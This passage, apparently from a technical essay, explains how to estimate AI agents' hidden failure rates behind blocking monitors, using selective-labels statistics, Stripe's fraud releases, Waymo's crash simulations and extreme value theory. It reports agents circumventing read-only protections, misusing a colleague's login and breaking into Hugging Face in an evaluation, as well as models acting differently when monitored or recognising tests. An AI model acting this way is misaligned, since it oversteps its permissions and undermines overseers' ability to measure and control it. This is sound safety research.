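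Separating *a* from *m* also requires the earlier corrections for false alarms and misses, and tasks that differ widely need separate estimates.

Estimates for 100 steps may not hold for 1,000. An agent that knows its limit may behave differently as the limit approaches. Even the early steps can change. In Zhao's four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared.

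Apart from any lasting change in the model's behaviour, removing the monitor raises a further problem because a block changes the rest of the session. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports a small test in which a monitor wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent achieved the authorised result in none of those cases. False alarms can therefore lower the completion hazard *s*, which would be higher without the monitor.

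Blocks also cause retries, because an agent has no reason to repeat an attempt that succeeded. If half the attempts in the worked example were such retries, the attempt rate without the monitor would be 1% per step instead of 2%, and about 25% of unmonitored sessions would end in an incident instead of 40%.

An analyst can avoid much of this by using only the first attempt in each session, whether or not the monitor blocked it. In the model, an unmonitored session ends at its first attempt, so the share of sessions with at least one attempt is the latent failure rate. Retries do not affect this share, and denial limits rarely do, because they take effect only after several blocks. Treating the share as the latent failure rate assumes that every first attempt would have caused harm if the monitor had let it through.

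## Estimating what a blocked action would have done

Some first attempts would have done no harm even if the monitor had let them through. A command to delete files may have pointed at an empty folder, or the agent might have noticed its mistake and restored the files. The monitor's log can't show which attempts these were, because the block prevented the outcome an analyst would need to see.

### Missing outcomes in bail and lending

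Courts have a similar gap in their records, because only defendants whom a judge releases on bail before trial can fail to return to court. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this problem its name. Lenders have it too, since applicants they reject never get the chance to repay, and they call their attempts to fill the gap reject inference.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a small-loans company that wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers. Repayment records showed whether the system was right to reject loans the officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans the officers had rejected. An analyst can still calculate the two extremes by assuming first that every unseen case would have turned out well, and then that every one would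 have turned out badly. If a monitor blocks something in 10% of sessions, the two estimates of the share of sessions that would have turned out badly differ by ten percentage points.

To narrow that range, the analyst has to assume something about why the outcomes are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains the main distinction. If a lender decides using only the information in its records, outcomes are "missing at random", and an analyst can compare rejected applicants with accepted ones whose records look the same. If a loan officer also rejects people because of a court judgment that isn't in the data, accepted and rejected applicants with the same records differ in risk, so the comparison is no longer valid.

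A monitor is easier to study in this respect than a judge or a loan officer, because a company can store everything the monitor read. But for an exact answer, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of approval. If a monitor blocks every command to wipe a disk, there are no allowed disk wipes to compare with the blocked ones.

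De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) likewise argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when there are no hidden factors. One remedy is to assume that cases experts consistently reject would have turned out badly. For agents, this would mean counting a block as prevented harm whenever several monitors agree on it, which is risky if the monitors are similar models that raise the same false alarms.

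Monitors produce some overlap between allowed and blocked actions by accident, because an inconsistent classifier like Cursor's probably allows some actions that it would have blocked on another run. The outcomes of those actions suggest what similar blocked actions would have done, but only for borderline cases.

### Comparing a strict monitor with a lenient one

Hidden factors matter again if the company didn't store the context of each decision, or if a person made some of the decisions. Economists often deal with them using a method James Heckman published in 1979, which fits two equations together. For a monitor, one equation would predict whether an action gets through and the other whether it does harm, allowing for hidden factors that affect both.

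The allowed actions alone can't show how much harm the blocked ones would have done. If the allowed actions rarely do harm, the monitor may have filtered out the dangerous ones, or there may have been few dangerous ones to begin with. To separate these explanations, the analyst needs a variable that affects blocking but is otherwise unrelated to harm. Groups of actions that differ in this variable start out equally dangerous, so any difference in the harm done by allowed actions must come from the blocking.

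Suppose a company assigns sessions at random to a lenient or a strict version of its monitor:

| | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with a block | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Sessions that end in harm | 250 | 50 |

The strict version intervenes in 2,000 more sessions and prevents harm in 200 more, so about 10% of the extra interventions prevented harm. This estimate assumes that the strict version blocks everything the lenient one does. The table doesn't show how often intervening would prevent harm in the 1,000 sessions in which both versions would intervene. Heckman's method extends the estimate to those sessions by assuming that the hidden factors follow a bell curve. Without a variable like the monitor's version, the whole estimate would depend on that assumption.

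Many variables that affect blocking are unsuitable for estimating what a blocked action would have done. Auto mode blocked more actions in production environments than in development ones, but the same command can also do more damage in production. The date of a software update is little better, because users and tasks may change at the same time.

Courts have a natural equivalent of the two versions, because they often assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release more defendants than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) bases its analysis on such differences between decision-makers. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for misconduct that nobody could observe.

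Kozodoi and colleagues had an unusual set of loans that a lender had approved at random, so they could check predictions about people whom the lender would normally reject. They concluded that reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid, is difficult and improves lending models only a little. They also found that testing such methods on previously accepted customers gives misleading results. A company would make the same mistake if it tested its correction for blocked actions only on actions its monitor allowed.

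### An upper limit on harm without the monitor

An analyst can set an upper limit on the latent failure rate without modelling what the blocked actions would have done. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) proved this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* for simulated robots that learn while a safety system overrides their dangerous moves.

Imagine the agent running with no monitor, and divide its sessions into two groups. In some, the agent never proposes anything that the monitor would have blocked. The monitor would have changed nothing in these sessions, so any harm in them would also happen with the monitor on. In the others, the agent proposes at least one such action, and at worst every one of these sessions ends in harm. Therefore

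*H*₀ ≤ *H*₁ + *I*

where *H*₀ is the probability that a session ends in harm without the monitor, *H*₁ is the same probability with the monitor, and *I* is the probability that the monitor intervenes at least once.

Suppose 0.1% of monitored sessions end in harm, all of them without a block, and another 10% contain a block. The latent failure rate is then at most 10.1%. Reporting only the incident rate would give a figure about a hundred times lower than that upper bound.

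An analyst can calculate the limit without knowing the monitor's error rates. False alarms raise *I*, which loosens the limit but doesn't make it wrong, and *H*₁ already includes harmful misses, provided that somebody notices them. Retries and denial limits don't matter either, since Wagener and colleagues show that an analyst can calculate *I* from sessions cut off at the first block.

The limit is closer to the true latent failure rate when more of the blocks prevented real harm. In the earlier worked example, where every attempt was harmful and there were no false alarms, 3.1% of monitored sessions ended in an incident and about 37.8% contained a block. The limit was therefore 40.9%, close to the true rate of 39.8%. For long sessions with occasional false alarms, the limit gives very little information. At Codex's rate, about half of 1,000-action sessions would contain a block, so the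 limit would be at least that high even if every block were a mistake.

To replace the limit with an estimate, the analyst needs one more number, the share *q* of sessions with a block that would have ended in harm:

*H*₀ = (share of sessions with harm but no block) + *I* × *q*

If *q* is one fifth, the latent failure rate in the example is 0.1% + 10% × 0.2 = 2.1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from *q*. If the company investigated 50 sessions with a block and found that ten would have ended in harm, the 95% interval for *q* would be about 11% to 33%, which would put the latent failure rate between 1.2% and 3.4%. By comparison, if the company had missed half of the harm in sessions without a block, the correct latent failure rate would be 2.2% instead of 2.1%.

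Both formulas assume that, up to the first block, the model acts the same way with or without the monitor. The proof covers one fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions. A language model that knows about the monitor may act differently because of it. If it avoided all forbidden actions while monitored, the only blocks would be false alarms, and the formula could give a limit close to 0.1% however dangerous the model was without the monitor. The formulas also assume that users act the same way in both cases, but people who know that nothing will stop the agent may read its commands more carefully.

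### Releasing some blocked actions at random

The most direct way to measure *q* is to let a few blocked actions through and see what happens. Payment companies do this with suspected fraud. In 2018, Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, described the method that Stripe, which processes online payments, uses to test its fraud detector. The detector gives each payment a risk score. In Manapat's example, Stripe blocks payments that score above 50 but releases a random 5% of them:

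| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments with a known outcome | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraud among those | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 payments with high scores, so the 4,000 frauds among those released represent 80,000. The detector's rule would catch 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The released payments also show that 80% of the payments the rule would block are fraudulent. This percentage corresponds to *q*.

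Stripe can learn more at the same cost by varying a payment's chance of release with its score. It releases many payments that score 51, which might easily be legitimate, and very few that score 100, which are almost certainly fraudulent. Each released payment then counts as 1/*p* payments, where *p* is its chance of release, as in a score-weighted audit. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

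Very small release probabilities make the estimates unstable, because a payment released with probability one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe tracked its detector over a moving 90-day window, the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Retries also cause problems, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole payment session, so each random decision covers one independent event.

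A company could do the same with an agent. If it released 5% of 600 blocked actions, each from a different session, it would see the outcomes of 30. If two of those did harm, it would estimate that about 40 of the 600 would have done harm, with a wide 95% interval of about 11 to 128 because the sample is so small. Some harm may also take weeks to appear. Stripe waits about 60 days before using its data so that cardholders have time to notice and dispute a payment.

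Stripe can afford to release suspicious payments because each fraud costs a known amount of money. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month. Even in lending, where the losses are also financial, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls a random sample of applicants very costly because it includes people the lender would normally refuse. Agents can do some kinds of harm that a company couldn't reasonably accept for any amount of money. A company could release a command to delete code that it has backed up, but not one that publishes customers' medical records, because the records couldn't be made private again.

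Random release therefore suits only reversible actions. Irreversible actions have a release probability of zero, so weighting can't correct for their absence from the sample. They probably include most of the serious harm, so the company can't assume that *q* is the same for them.

### Waymo's simulations of what would have happened

For irreversible actions, a company can use replay, which means continuing the session from the blocked action in a simulated environment. The company copies the files, permissions and conversation as they were at the moment of the block. It then lets the blocked action succeed in the copy and has the same model carry on. Software or another AI model supplies the results of later commands and the user's replies. A grader then decides whether the session ended in harm. Each block needs several replays because the model can act differently each time.

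Developers of self-driving cars made this kind of estimate years earlier. During tests, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks dangerous. Like a block, the takeover prevents the company from seeing what would have happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with such drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel.

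For each takeover, Waymo gave its driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data, and simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds. It used the software version that had been running at the time. A newer version would have been misleading, because Waymo had already improved it using lessons from the same takeovers. A company that replays an agent's blocked actions after updating the model would have the same problem.

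Waymo then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road. An overlap didn't prove that they would have collided. For example, the software might have braked for a pedestrian when the human driver didn't. The recording would then show the car behind continuing at full speed, but its driver would probably have braked too if the car in front had. In such cases, Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how people react to avoid a crash.

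The cars had 20 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and the simulations predicted 27 more if drivers had not taken over. In two of the actual contacts, the driver had taken over first and the simulation predicted a worse collision without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues count those two by their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. In the eight most serious contacts, an airbag opened or would have opened, and five of those eight were simulated. A count of actual contacts alone would have missed more than half of the events and most of the worst ones.

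More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so there must have been at least 29,000 takeovers. If Waymo had assumed the worst about each one, as in the limit *H*₁ + *I*, it would have counted more than 29,000 contacts instead of 47.

The simulations depend on assumptions that could be wrong. In one, the simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane at night, and a vehicle driving the wrong way hit it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too drunk, tired or otherwise impaired to swerve. A swerve might have prevented the collision. Waymo also ran each simulation with a single fixed reaction from other road users, although real reaction times vary. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes one check for such errors. The company drives real cars on a closed course to confirm, for instance, that they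 brake as hard as the simulation assumes.

### Continuation Audits

Simulating an agent's session is harder in some ways than predicting a few seconds of motion, as Waymo had to. A coding agent may work for hours, and the simulation has to generate every file, error message and reply that the agent sees. The best published evidence that this can be done convincingly comes from Lim and Neo's method, Continuation Audits, which starts from real coding sessions in the SWE-chat collection.

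A language model first picks a natural point to cut the session, after the agent has finished replying to the user. A second model, the auditor, then plays the user and the computer, and steers the session towards a chosen temptation. The model under test continues as the agent for up to three exchanges. A judge model then reads the whole session but grades only what happened after the cut.

Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 sessions, three scenarios and three models. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails while a colleague's working login is in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent needs to edit is read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions, so the agent has no reason to change anything.

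| Scenario | Overstepped in 100 audits, by model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a colleague's login | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Changes files when the user only asked questions | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |
| Gets around the read-only protection | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

The scenario mattered far more than the model, so a value of *q* from one kind of block can't be used for another. The instructions mattered too. An agent could reasonably think a file was read-only by mistake and that it should fix this, so Lim and Neo repeated that scenario with a written rule against editing protected files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits.

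To test realism, Lim and Neo showed a judge pairs of transcripts and asked which was more realistic. One transcript in each pair was a real session from a separate set. The judge chose the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original sessions they came from 43% of the time, so the simulated part barely reduced how realistic they seemed. The judge chose audits that an AI model had invented from scratch only 29% of the time. These comparisons covered continuations of only ten of the 100 sessions.

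The audits began from ordinary sessions with no known misconduct, so they don't show how often a blocked action would have led to harm. Lim and Neo describe two projects that come closer. The UK's AI Security Institute takes invented sessions in which an agent has begun to sabotage its task, cuts them short, and asks a model to continue them. Anthropic has started audits from internal coding sessions selected for the purpose. A replay of a monitor's blocks would start from a real session that contains a real attempt.

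### Simulator errors and models that recognise a test

A replay can look realistic and still be wrong. In several of Lim and Neo's audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so it had no chance to misuse the login. A replay with the same fault would make a blocked action look harmless because the simulation left out what the agent would have found next. A replay might also overstate the harm, for example if the simulated server accepts a stolen password that the real one would have rejected.

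A company can measure both errors by replaying sessions whose outcomes it already knows, such as ones in which the monitor allowed everything. It can then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the simulator, as with the monitor. Suppose replays show harm in 20% of sessions with a block, but the simulator shows harm in 10% of harmless sessions and 90% of harmful ones. The corrected *q* is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%, and the latent failure rate in the earlier example falls from 2.1% to about 1.4%.

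The model may also notice the simulation and behave better than it would have in the real session. If it noticed half the time and then always behaved well, replays that showed harm in 20% of sessions would imply a true *q* of 40% and a latent failure rate of 4.1%. But a model might instead take more risks in a simulation because nothing real is at stake, so replays could underestimate or overestimate *q*.

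Lim and Neo found little sign that the models recognized the test. No model said outright that it was in a test, and models expressed a suspicion in only five of the 900 transcripts, compared with one in 100 real sessions. In one of the five, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". But this check detects only suspicions that a model writes down.

A model may also notice that it didn't write the earlier part of the session. All of Lim and Neo's sessions came from Claude Code, but they tested no Claude models. A company that replays sessions in which its own agent was blocked can avoid this by using the model that produced them.

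### Whether blocking destroys evidence

In 2026, some critics of blocking monitors argued that blocks remove the most informative part of a session, because an agent's misconduct can build up gradually. An agent may explore its surroundings, find a flaw in a shared storage system, use the flaw to communicate with other agents and finally break into another company. If a monitor stops the second step, the log shows only a minor offence. In the critics' example, which uses invented numbers, turning blocking off makes a fatal accident a hundred times as likely, but if the model is capable of causing one, the chance that anyone finds out rises from 10% to 90%.

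Their main example is the OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents used an unauthorised message board. In July 2026, agents in that evaluation, which had no blocking monitor, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in led to an outside investigation and a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that has urged companies to adopt blocking monitors, had argued the opposite about a year earlier. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the best way to gather evidence of danger were to avoid looking for it, and that catching an AI trying to launch an unmonitored copy of itself should have much the same effect as discovering afterwards that it had succeeded. The critics reply that if a monitor had stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, a few researchers would have ended the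 evaluation and told nobody. That is a guess, and one incident can't settle how companies or governments generally respond to caught attempts.

Much of this dispute is about what would persuade people to act, but for estimating the latent failure rate, each side is right about a different quantity. The limit *H*₁ + *I* doesn't depend on anything after the first caught attempt in each session, which the log preserves. In the earlier example, caught attempts are therefore enough to show that the rate is at most 10.1%, but not whether it is near 10.1% or near 0.1%. That depends on *q*, which blocking hides. Stripe had a similar problem when it retrained its fraud detector after a year of blocking. The new version performed much worse, which Manapat attributes mainly to the missing outcomes of blocked payments rather than to changes in fraudsters' behaviour.

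The critics accept that companies will keep blocking, so they propose simulating how the serious cases would have continued. A classifier would rate the severity of each blocked action. If the rating passed some threshold, the whole session would continue in a simulated environment, where another model would invent the results of commands or people would supervise. Companies would have to report their methods and the worst simulated outcomes in their safety assessments. The critics admit that this is hard at present, since investigating a single incident as complex as the Hugging Face break-in can take weeks or months, and that the work would need to be automated.

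Replaying only the severe blocks would help find the worst cases but would give a poor estimate of *q*, because, by the critics' own argument, some blocks that look minor would have led to serious harm. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 sessions contain a block, and the classifier rates 500 of them as severe. The company replays all 500, and 300 end in harm. It also replays a random one in 50 of the other 9,500, and 34 of those 190 end in harm, which scales up to an estimated 1,700 sessions. The total is 2,000, so *q* is one fifth and the latent failure rate is 2.1%, as before. Without the random sample, the company would have found only the 300 and estimated the rate at 0.4%.

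## What the size of a clipped action shows

A company needs replays because a block removes everything that would have followed, but a clip can preserve part of that information. If a monitor cuts a request for a thirty-day access key to one day, the company can tell without a simulation that the agent exceeded the limit by 29 days. Most research on clipping concerns robots and vehicles, because their actions are mostly numbers of this kind, such as a speed or a steering angle.

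### Projection and backup controllers

Engineers call a monitor that corrects a machine's actions a safety filter. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe a widely used type that clips actions by a calculation called projection:

*u*ₑ = arg min ½‖*v* − *u*‖², over all *v* in *P*(*x*)

Here *u* is the proposed action, *u*ₑ is the executed one, and *P*(*x*) is the set of actions permitted in situation *x*. The filter selects the action *v* in that set closest to *u*. If *u* is permitted, it is the closest action, so the filter changes nothing. With a single upper limit *c*, the formula reduces to *u*ₑ = min(*u*, *c*).

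The set of permitted actions usually depends on the situation. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a common rule that limits how fast the safety margin can shrink, and the limit falls as the margin gets smaller. Suppose the margin is a robot's distance from an obstacle, and the rule allows one metre per second of approach for each metre of distance. A proposal to approach at 2 metres per second is then permitted when the robot is two metres away, but is 1.5 metres per second too fast at half a metre, where the limit is 0.5.

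Other filters switch to a backup controller when they reject a proposal. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues call this action replacement in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and point out that the new action need not be related to the proposed one. If the model driving a car proposes to accelerate slightly too hard and the filter brakes to a stop instead, the two actions are far apart although the violation was small. An analyst with such a log should measure the distance from the proposal to the nearest permitted action, which the filter never calculated.

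*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, which blends the proposal with a safe action and gives the safe action more weight as the risk rises. If the log contains the weight and the safe action, an analyst can calculate the proposal, unless the safe action had all the weight.

### Logs with and without the proposal

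If a projection filter's log keeps both the action the model proposed and the one that replaced it, the distance between them measures how far past the limit the model would have gone in that step. According to Markgraf and colleagues, developers already use this distance in training, often by subtracting from the model's reward a penalty proportional to the distance squared, so that the model learns to propose permitted actions.

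The distance between a proposed action and the limit doesn't measure harm, since driving one metre per second too fast is worse near a pedestrian than on an empty road. Consecutive clips can also be part of the same event. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and keeps trying to exceed a limit for five seconds produces 50 clips, so an analyst might keep only the largest excess from each episode.

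Different proposals can lead to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If the limit is 1, proposals of 1.1 and 10 both become 1. A log that keeps only executed actions therefore has a cluster of values exactly at the limit. These values are censored, like the sessions that ended early, because the analyst knows only that each proposal was at least as large as the limit.

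The standard method for such data is the Tobit model. The economist James Tobin developed it in 1958 for household spending, where many households spend nothing on a given item and none can spend less than nothing. The analyst assumes that the proposals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then looks for the mean and spread that make the log most probable:

likelihood = [product of *f*(*x*ᵢ) over the unclipped actions] × [1 − *F*(*c*)]ᵏ

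An unclipped action contributes a factor of *f*(*x*ᵢ) to the likelihood, the height of the density curve at its value. Each of the *k* clipped actions contributes 1 − *F*(*c*), the probability that a proposal exceeds the limit *c*.

Suppose a vehicle's proposed accelerations have a mean of 1 metre per second squared and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the filter caps acceleration at 1. The filter clips half the proposals. The executed actions have a mean of 0.8, and the unclipped ones alone have a mean of 0.6, so both means make the model look more cautious than it is. The Tobit model recovers the true mean of 1. An analyst can also let the mean depend on road type or model version, for example to compare two models behind the same filter.

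### One log and two very different tails

The Tobit model is much less reliable for questions about large excesses. Suppose another vehicle's proposals are centred on 0, the limit is still 1, and 2.3% of executed actions are at the limit. If the proposals follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation must be 0.5. But they might instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and falls away more slowly at the extremes:

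| | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals above 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Average excess of those proposals | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Proposals above 2 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Proposals above 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20,000 |

The Laplace distribution makes a proposal above 2 about 33 times as likely, and one above 3 about 50,000 times as likely, although the filter clips the same share of actions under both distributions.

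The values below the limit don't determine the shape of the curve above it. A long log would show whether the peak is sharp or rounded, but proposals could still follow the normal curve up to 1 and the Laplace curve beyond it. The executed actions would then look exactly as they would if the normal curve applied throughout, however long the log was, yet one proposal in 1,000 would exceed 2. An analyst who uses the Tobit model to estimate large excesses is therefore assuming that the normal curve continues above the limit, which the log can't confirm.

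If the log includes the proposals, the two distributions are easy to tell apart. In 100,000 actions, about three proposals would exceed 2 under the normal distribution, compared with 106 under the Laplace. Storing this one extra number per action therefore lets a company learn something it cannot recover from the executed actions alone.

### Extreme value theory

Even if the log stores every proposal, the most dangerous excesses may be too rare to appear in it. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses more moderate events to estimate how often such rare ones occur. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record.

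One version of the method takes all the values above a high threshold and looks at how far each exceeds it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, if the threshold is high enough. The share of excesses larger than *y* is

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* describes the typical size of an excess, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly large ones become rare. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), and each further step past the threshold makes an excess rarer by the same factor, as in the Laplace distribution. If *ξ* is positive, very large excesses are more common than when it is zero. If *ξ* is negative, excesses have a maximum size.

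Small errors in the shape, *ξ*, can greatly change how often large proposals are predicted to occur. Suppose the vehicle's log contains 100 clipped proposals with a scale of 0.325, and the best estimate of *ξ* is zero. The 95% interval for *ξ* would run from about −0.2 to 0.2. With the scale held fixed, a proposal above 3 would occur once in 20,000 actions at the best estimate and once in 2,400 at the upper end of the interval. At the lower end it would never occur, because no proposal could exceed about 2.6.

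### A test against recorded crashes

Road safety researchers can check the method against police records of crashes. For *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko studied right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. They filmed each junction for about eight hours and measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it on a crossing path, with a gap of zero meaning a collision. Their longer report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, explains that they measured the gaps by hand, frame by frame, because neither of the two automated systems they tried was accurate enough.

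Songchitruksa and Tarko fitted an extreme value model to the short gaps and extrapolated to a gap of zero, without using any crash data. At seven of the 12 junctions, the estimated number of crashes fell within the 95% interval based on recorded crashes. Exact estimates would have missed fewer than one of the 12 intervals on average, so five misses is a poor result. But the estimates were also very uncertain because they came from only eight hours of film. In a simulation, the researchers found that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash records.

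The result is moderately encouraging for anyone with a log of proposals, and some later work has done better. Hussain, Ali and colleagues filmed three junctions in Queensland for four days each for *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* (2024). Their average estimates all fell within the intervals for recorded rear-end crashes.

Estimates can easily fall within such intervals when crashes are rare, though. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) applied the method to simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds. One junction had one crash a year, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.9. When they fitted a curve to each of five simulated hours and averaged the estimates, they got 1.79 crashes a year there. When they fitted a single curve to all five hours combined,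 they got 0.01. The averaged estimates fell within the intervals at all five junctions, but the combined estimates did so at only three.

At another junction, the combined data gave a negative shape. By the formula above, the fitted curve ends about a quarter of a second short of a collision, which would make a crash impossible, but police had recorded two crashes there in three years.

### When large excesses have a different cause

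Extreme value theory assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed (*Road safety of passing maneuvers*, 2018), but it does not need a fixed ratio of minor to severe events.

Sometimes the data show that this assumption is wrong. Liu and colleagues also simulated traffic using a simple rule-based driver model with its default settings. The times to collision fell into separate clusters, probably because of those settings. The fitted curves were invalid at four of the five junctions, and the estimate at the fifth was zero.

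The more dangerous failure comes without warning. Suppose the vehicle's ordinary proposals follow the normal distribution in the table, but once in 100,000 actions a faulty sensor makes the model propose an acceleration of 5. A log of 10,000 actions would contain about 230 clips, with a 90% chance that none came from the fault. An analyst who saw only a smooth set of small excesses might estimate that proposals above 3 happen once in a billion actions, when the true rate is ten thousand times higher.

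Liu and colleagues found something similar in their more realistic simulator, a model trained on recordings of real traffic. Crash estimates based on its near misses were reasonable, but those based on the crashes it produced were not. It produced no crashes at three of the junctions, and its rates at the other two were equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 a year, compared with real rates of 0.67 and 2.67. Liu and colleagues think the simulator had not learned how crashes happen because its training data contained few or none.

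AI agents probably have this problem too. An agent may often ask for a key that lasts slightly too long because a longer one is convenient. A request for a permanent key could have the same cause, but it could also come from instructions that an attacker planted in a file. A reader of the logs couldn't tell from the number and size of the small excesses how often attackers cause such requests.

### Actions with no natural distance

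Some actions of language-model agents have a measurable size, such as how many days a key would last, how much money a transfer would move or how many files a command would delete. But agents tend to choose round numbers, for example 7, 30 or 365 days, so the excesses may form clusters like those in the rule-based traffic model.

Agents that know a limit may also propose exactly that limit. Suppose an agent requests a one-day key 900 times and a thirty-day key 100 times, and the monitor clips the thirty-day requests to one day. A log of executed requests would contain 1,000 one-day keys, and a Tobit analysis would treat all of them as clipped. Claude Code's exported record has this ambiguity by default, because it lists clipped actions as accepted and omits the details of the action.

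Most agent actions have no size. Krasowski and colleagues note that it may be impossible to define a distance between discrete actions, which are separate options rather than points on a scale. Comparing the wording of commands is a poor substitute, since a command that deletes one folder can differ by a single character from one that deletes a whole disk. Publishing a private report also has no nearest permitted version, so a monitor would block it rather than clip it.

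A company can instead score each blocked action for severity, as Anthropic did with whole sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Ranking actions by score is enough to choose cases for replay or to check whether serious blocks have become more common, provided the same grader scores the earlier and later actions.

Severity scores can't be extrapolated the way distances can. Suppose 1,000 blocks score at least 1, 100 score at least 2 and ten score at least 3. Extending that pattern gives one block that scores at least 4. But whoever wrote the scale could have defined a 4 as slightly worse than a 3 or as a catastrophe, and the first three counts would be the same either way. A scale that stops at 10 also hides differences among the worst cases, since wiping one database and wiping a thousand may both get a 10. Where possible, it is better to record a quantity as well, such as the number of customers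 affected or the hours needed to restore the data.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a different continuous scale for language models, the probability that a request produces a forbidden response. A model may respond differently each time it receives the same request, so every request has some probability of producing a forbidden response, even if none has appeared yet. Jones and colleagues estimated this probability for each request in a test set and took the ten highest values. After they transformed the probabilities with two logarithms, the highest values lay close to a straight line, which they extended to much larger numbers of requests. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

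A company could restart an agent many times from the same point in a session and count how often it proposes an action with a severity of, say, 9 or more. The score would then only need to define the behaviour, and the company would extrapolate from probabilities, which, unlike severity scores, have a natural scale. This would take a lot of computation, because an agent can word a forbidden action in many ways. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided that computation by calculating the probability of one specific response.

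The method also requires test cases that resemble actual use. Jones and colleagues warn that a small test set may miss the extreme cases, and that forecasts based on only ten values depend heavily on which requests happened to be in the set. If the worst behaviour occurs only in a kind of session the company never sampled, the forecast will miss it, just as the vehicle's log missed the faulty sensor.

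## What near-miss reporting teaches about minor and severe events

Extrapolating from small excesses to large ones works only if the same process produces both. Most blocks have no size to extrapolate from, but we can still ask whether the minor things an agent often tries come from the same process as the severe things it might try one day. Safety researchers have argued about a similar question since 1931, using near-miss records from factories, railways, mines and aircraft.

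### When a block is a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Definitions differ on what must have prevented the harm. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) uses the term for events in which chance helped to avert a failure. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) uses it for events in which a barrier or a timely recovery prevented the harm.

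A monitor is a barrier, so a block is a near miss in Wright's sense only if the agent really attempted something forbidden and the action would have done harm. Of the 600 blocks in the earlier log of 100,000 actions, about 200 were real attempts. If one in five of those would have done harm, the log contains about 40 near misses. A company that counted all 600 blocks as near misses would then overstate the number by a factor of about 15.

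The blocks also leave out near misses in which the monitor allows a harmful action that then fails by luck, such as an attempt to log in to a colleague's account with a password that has expired.

### Voluntary reports and automatic counts

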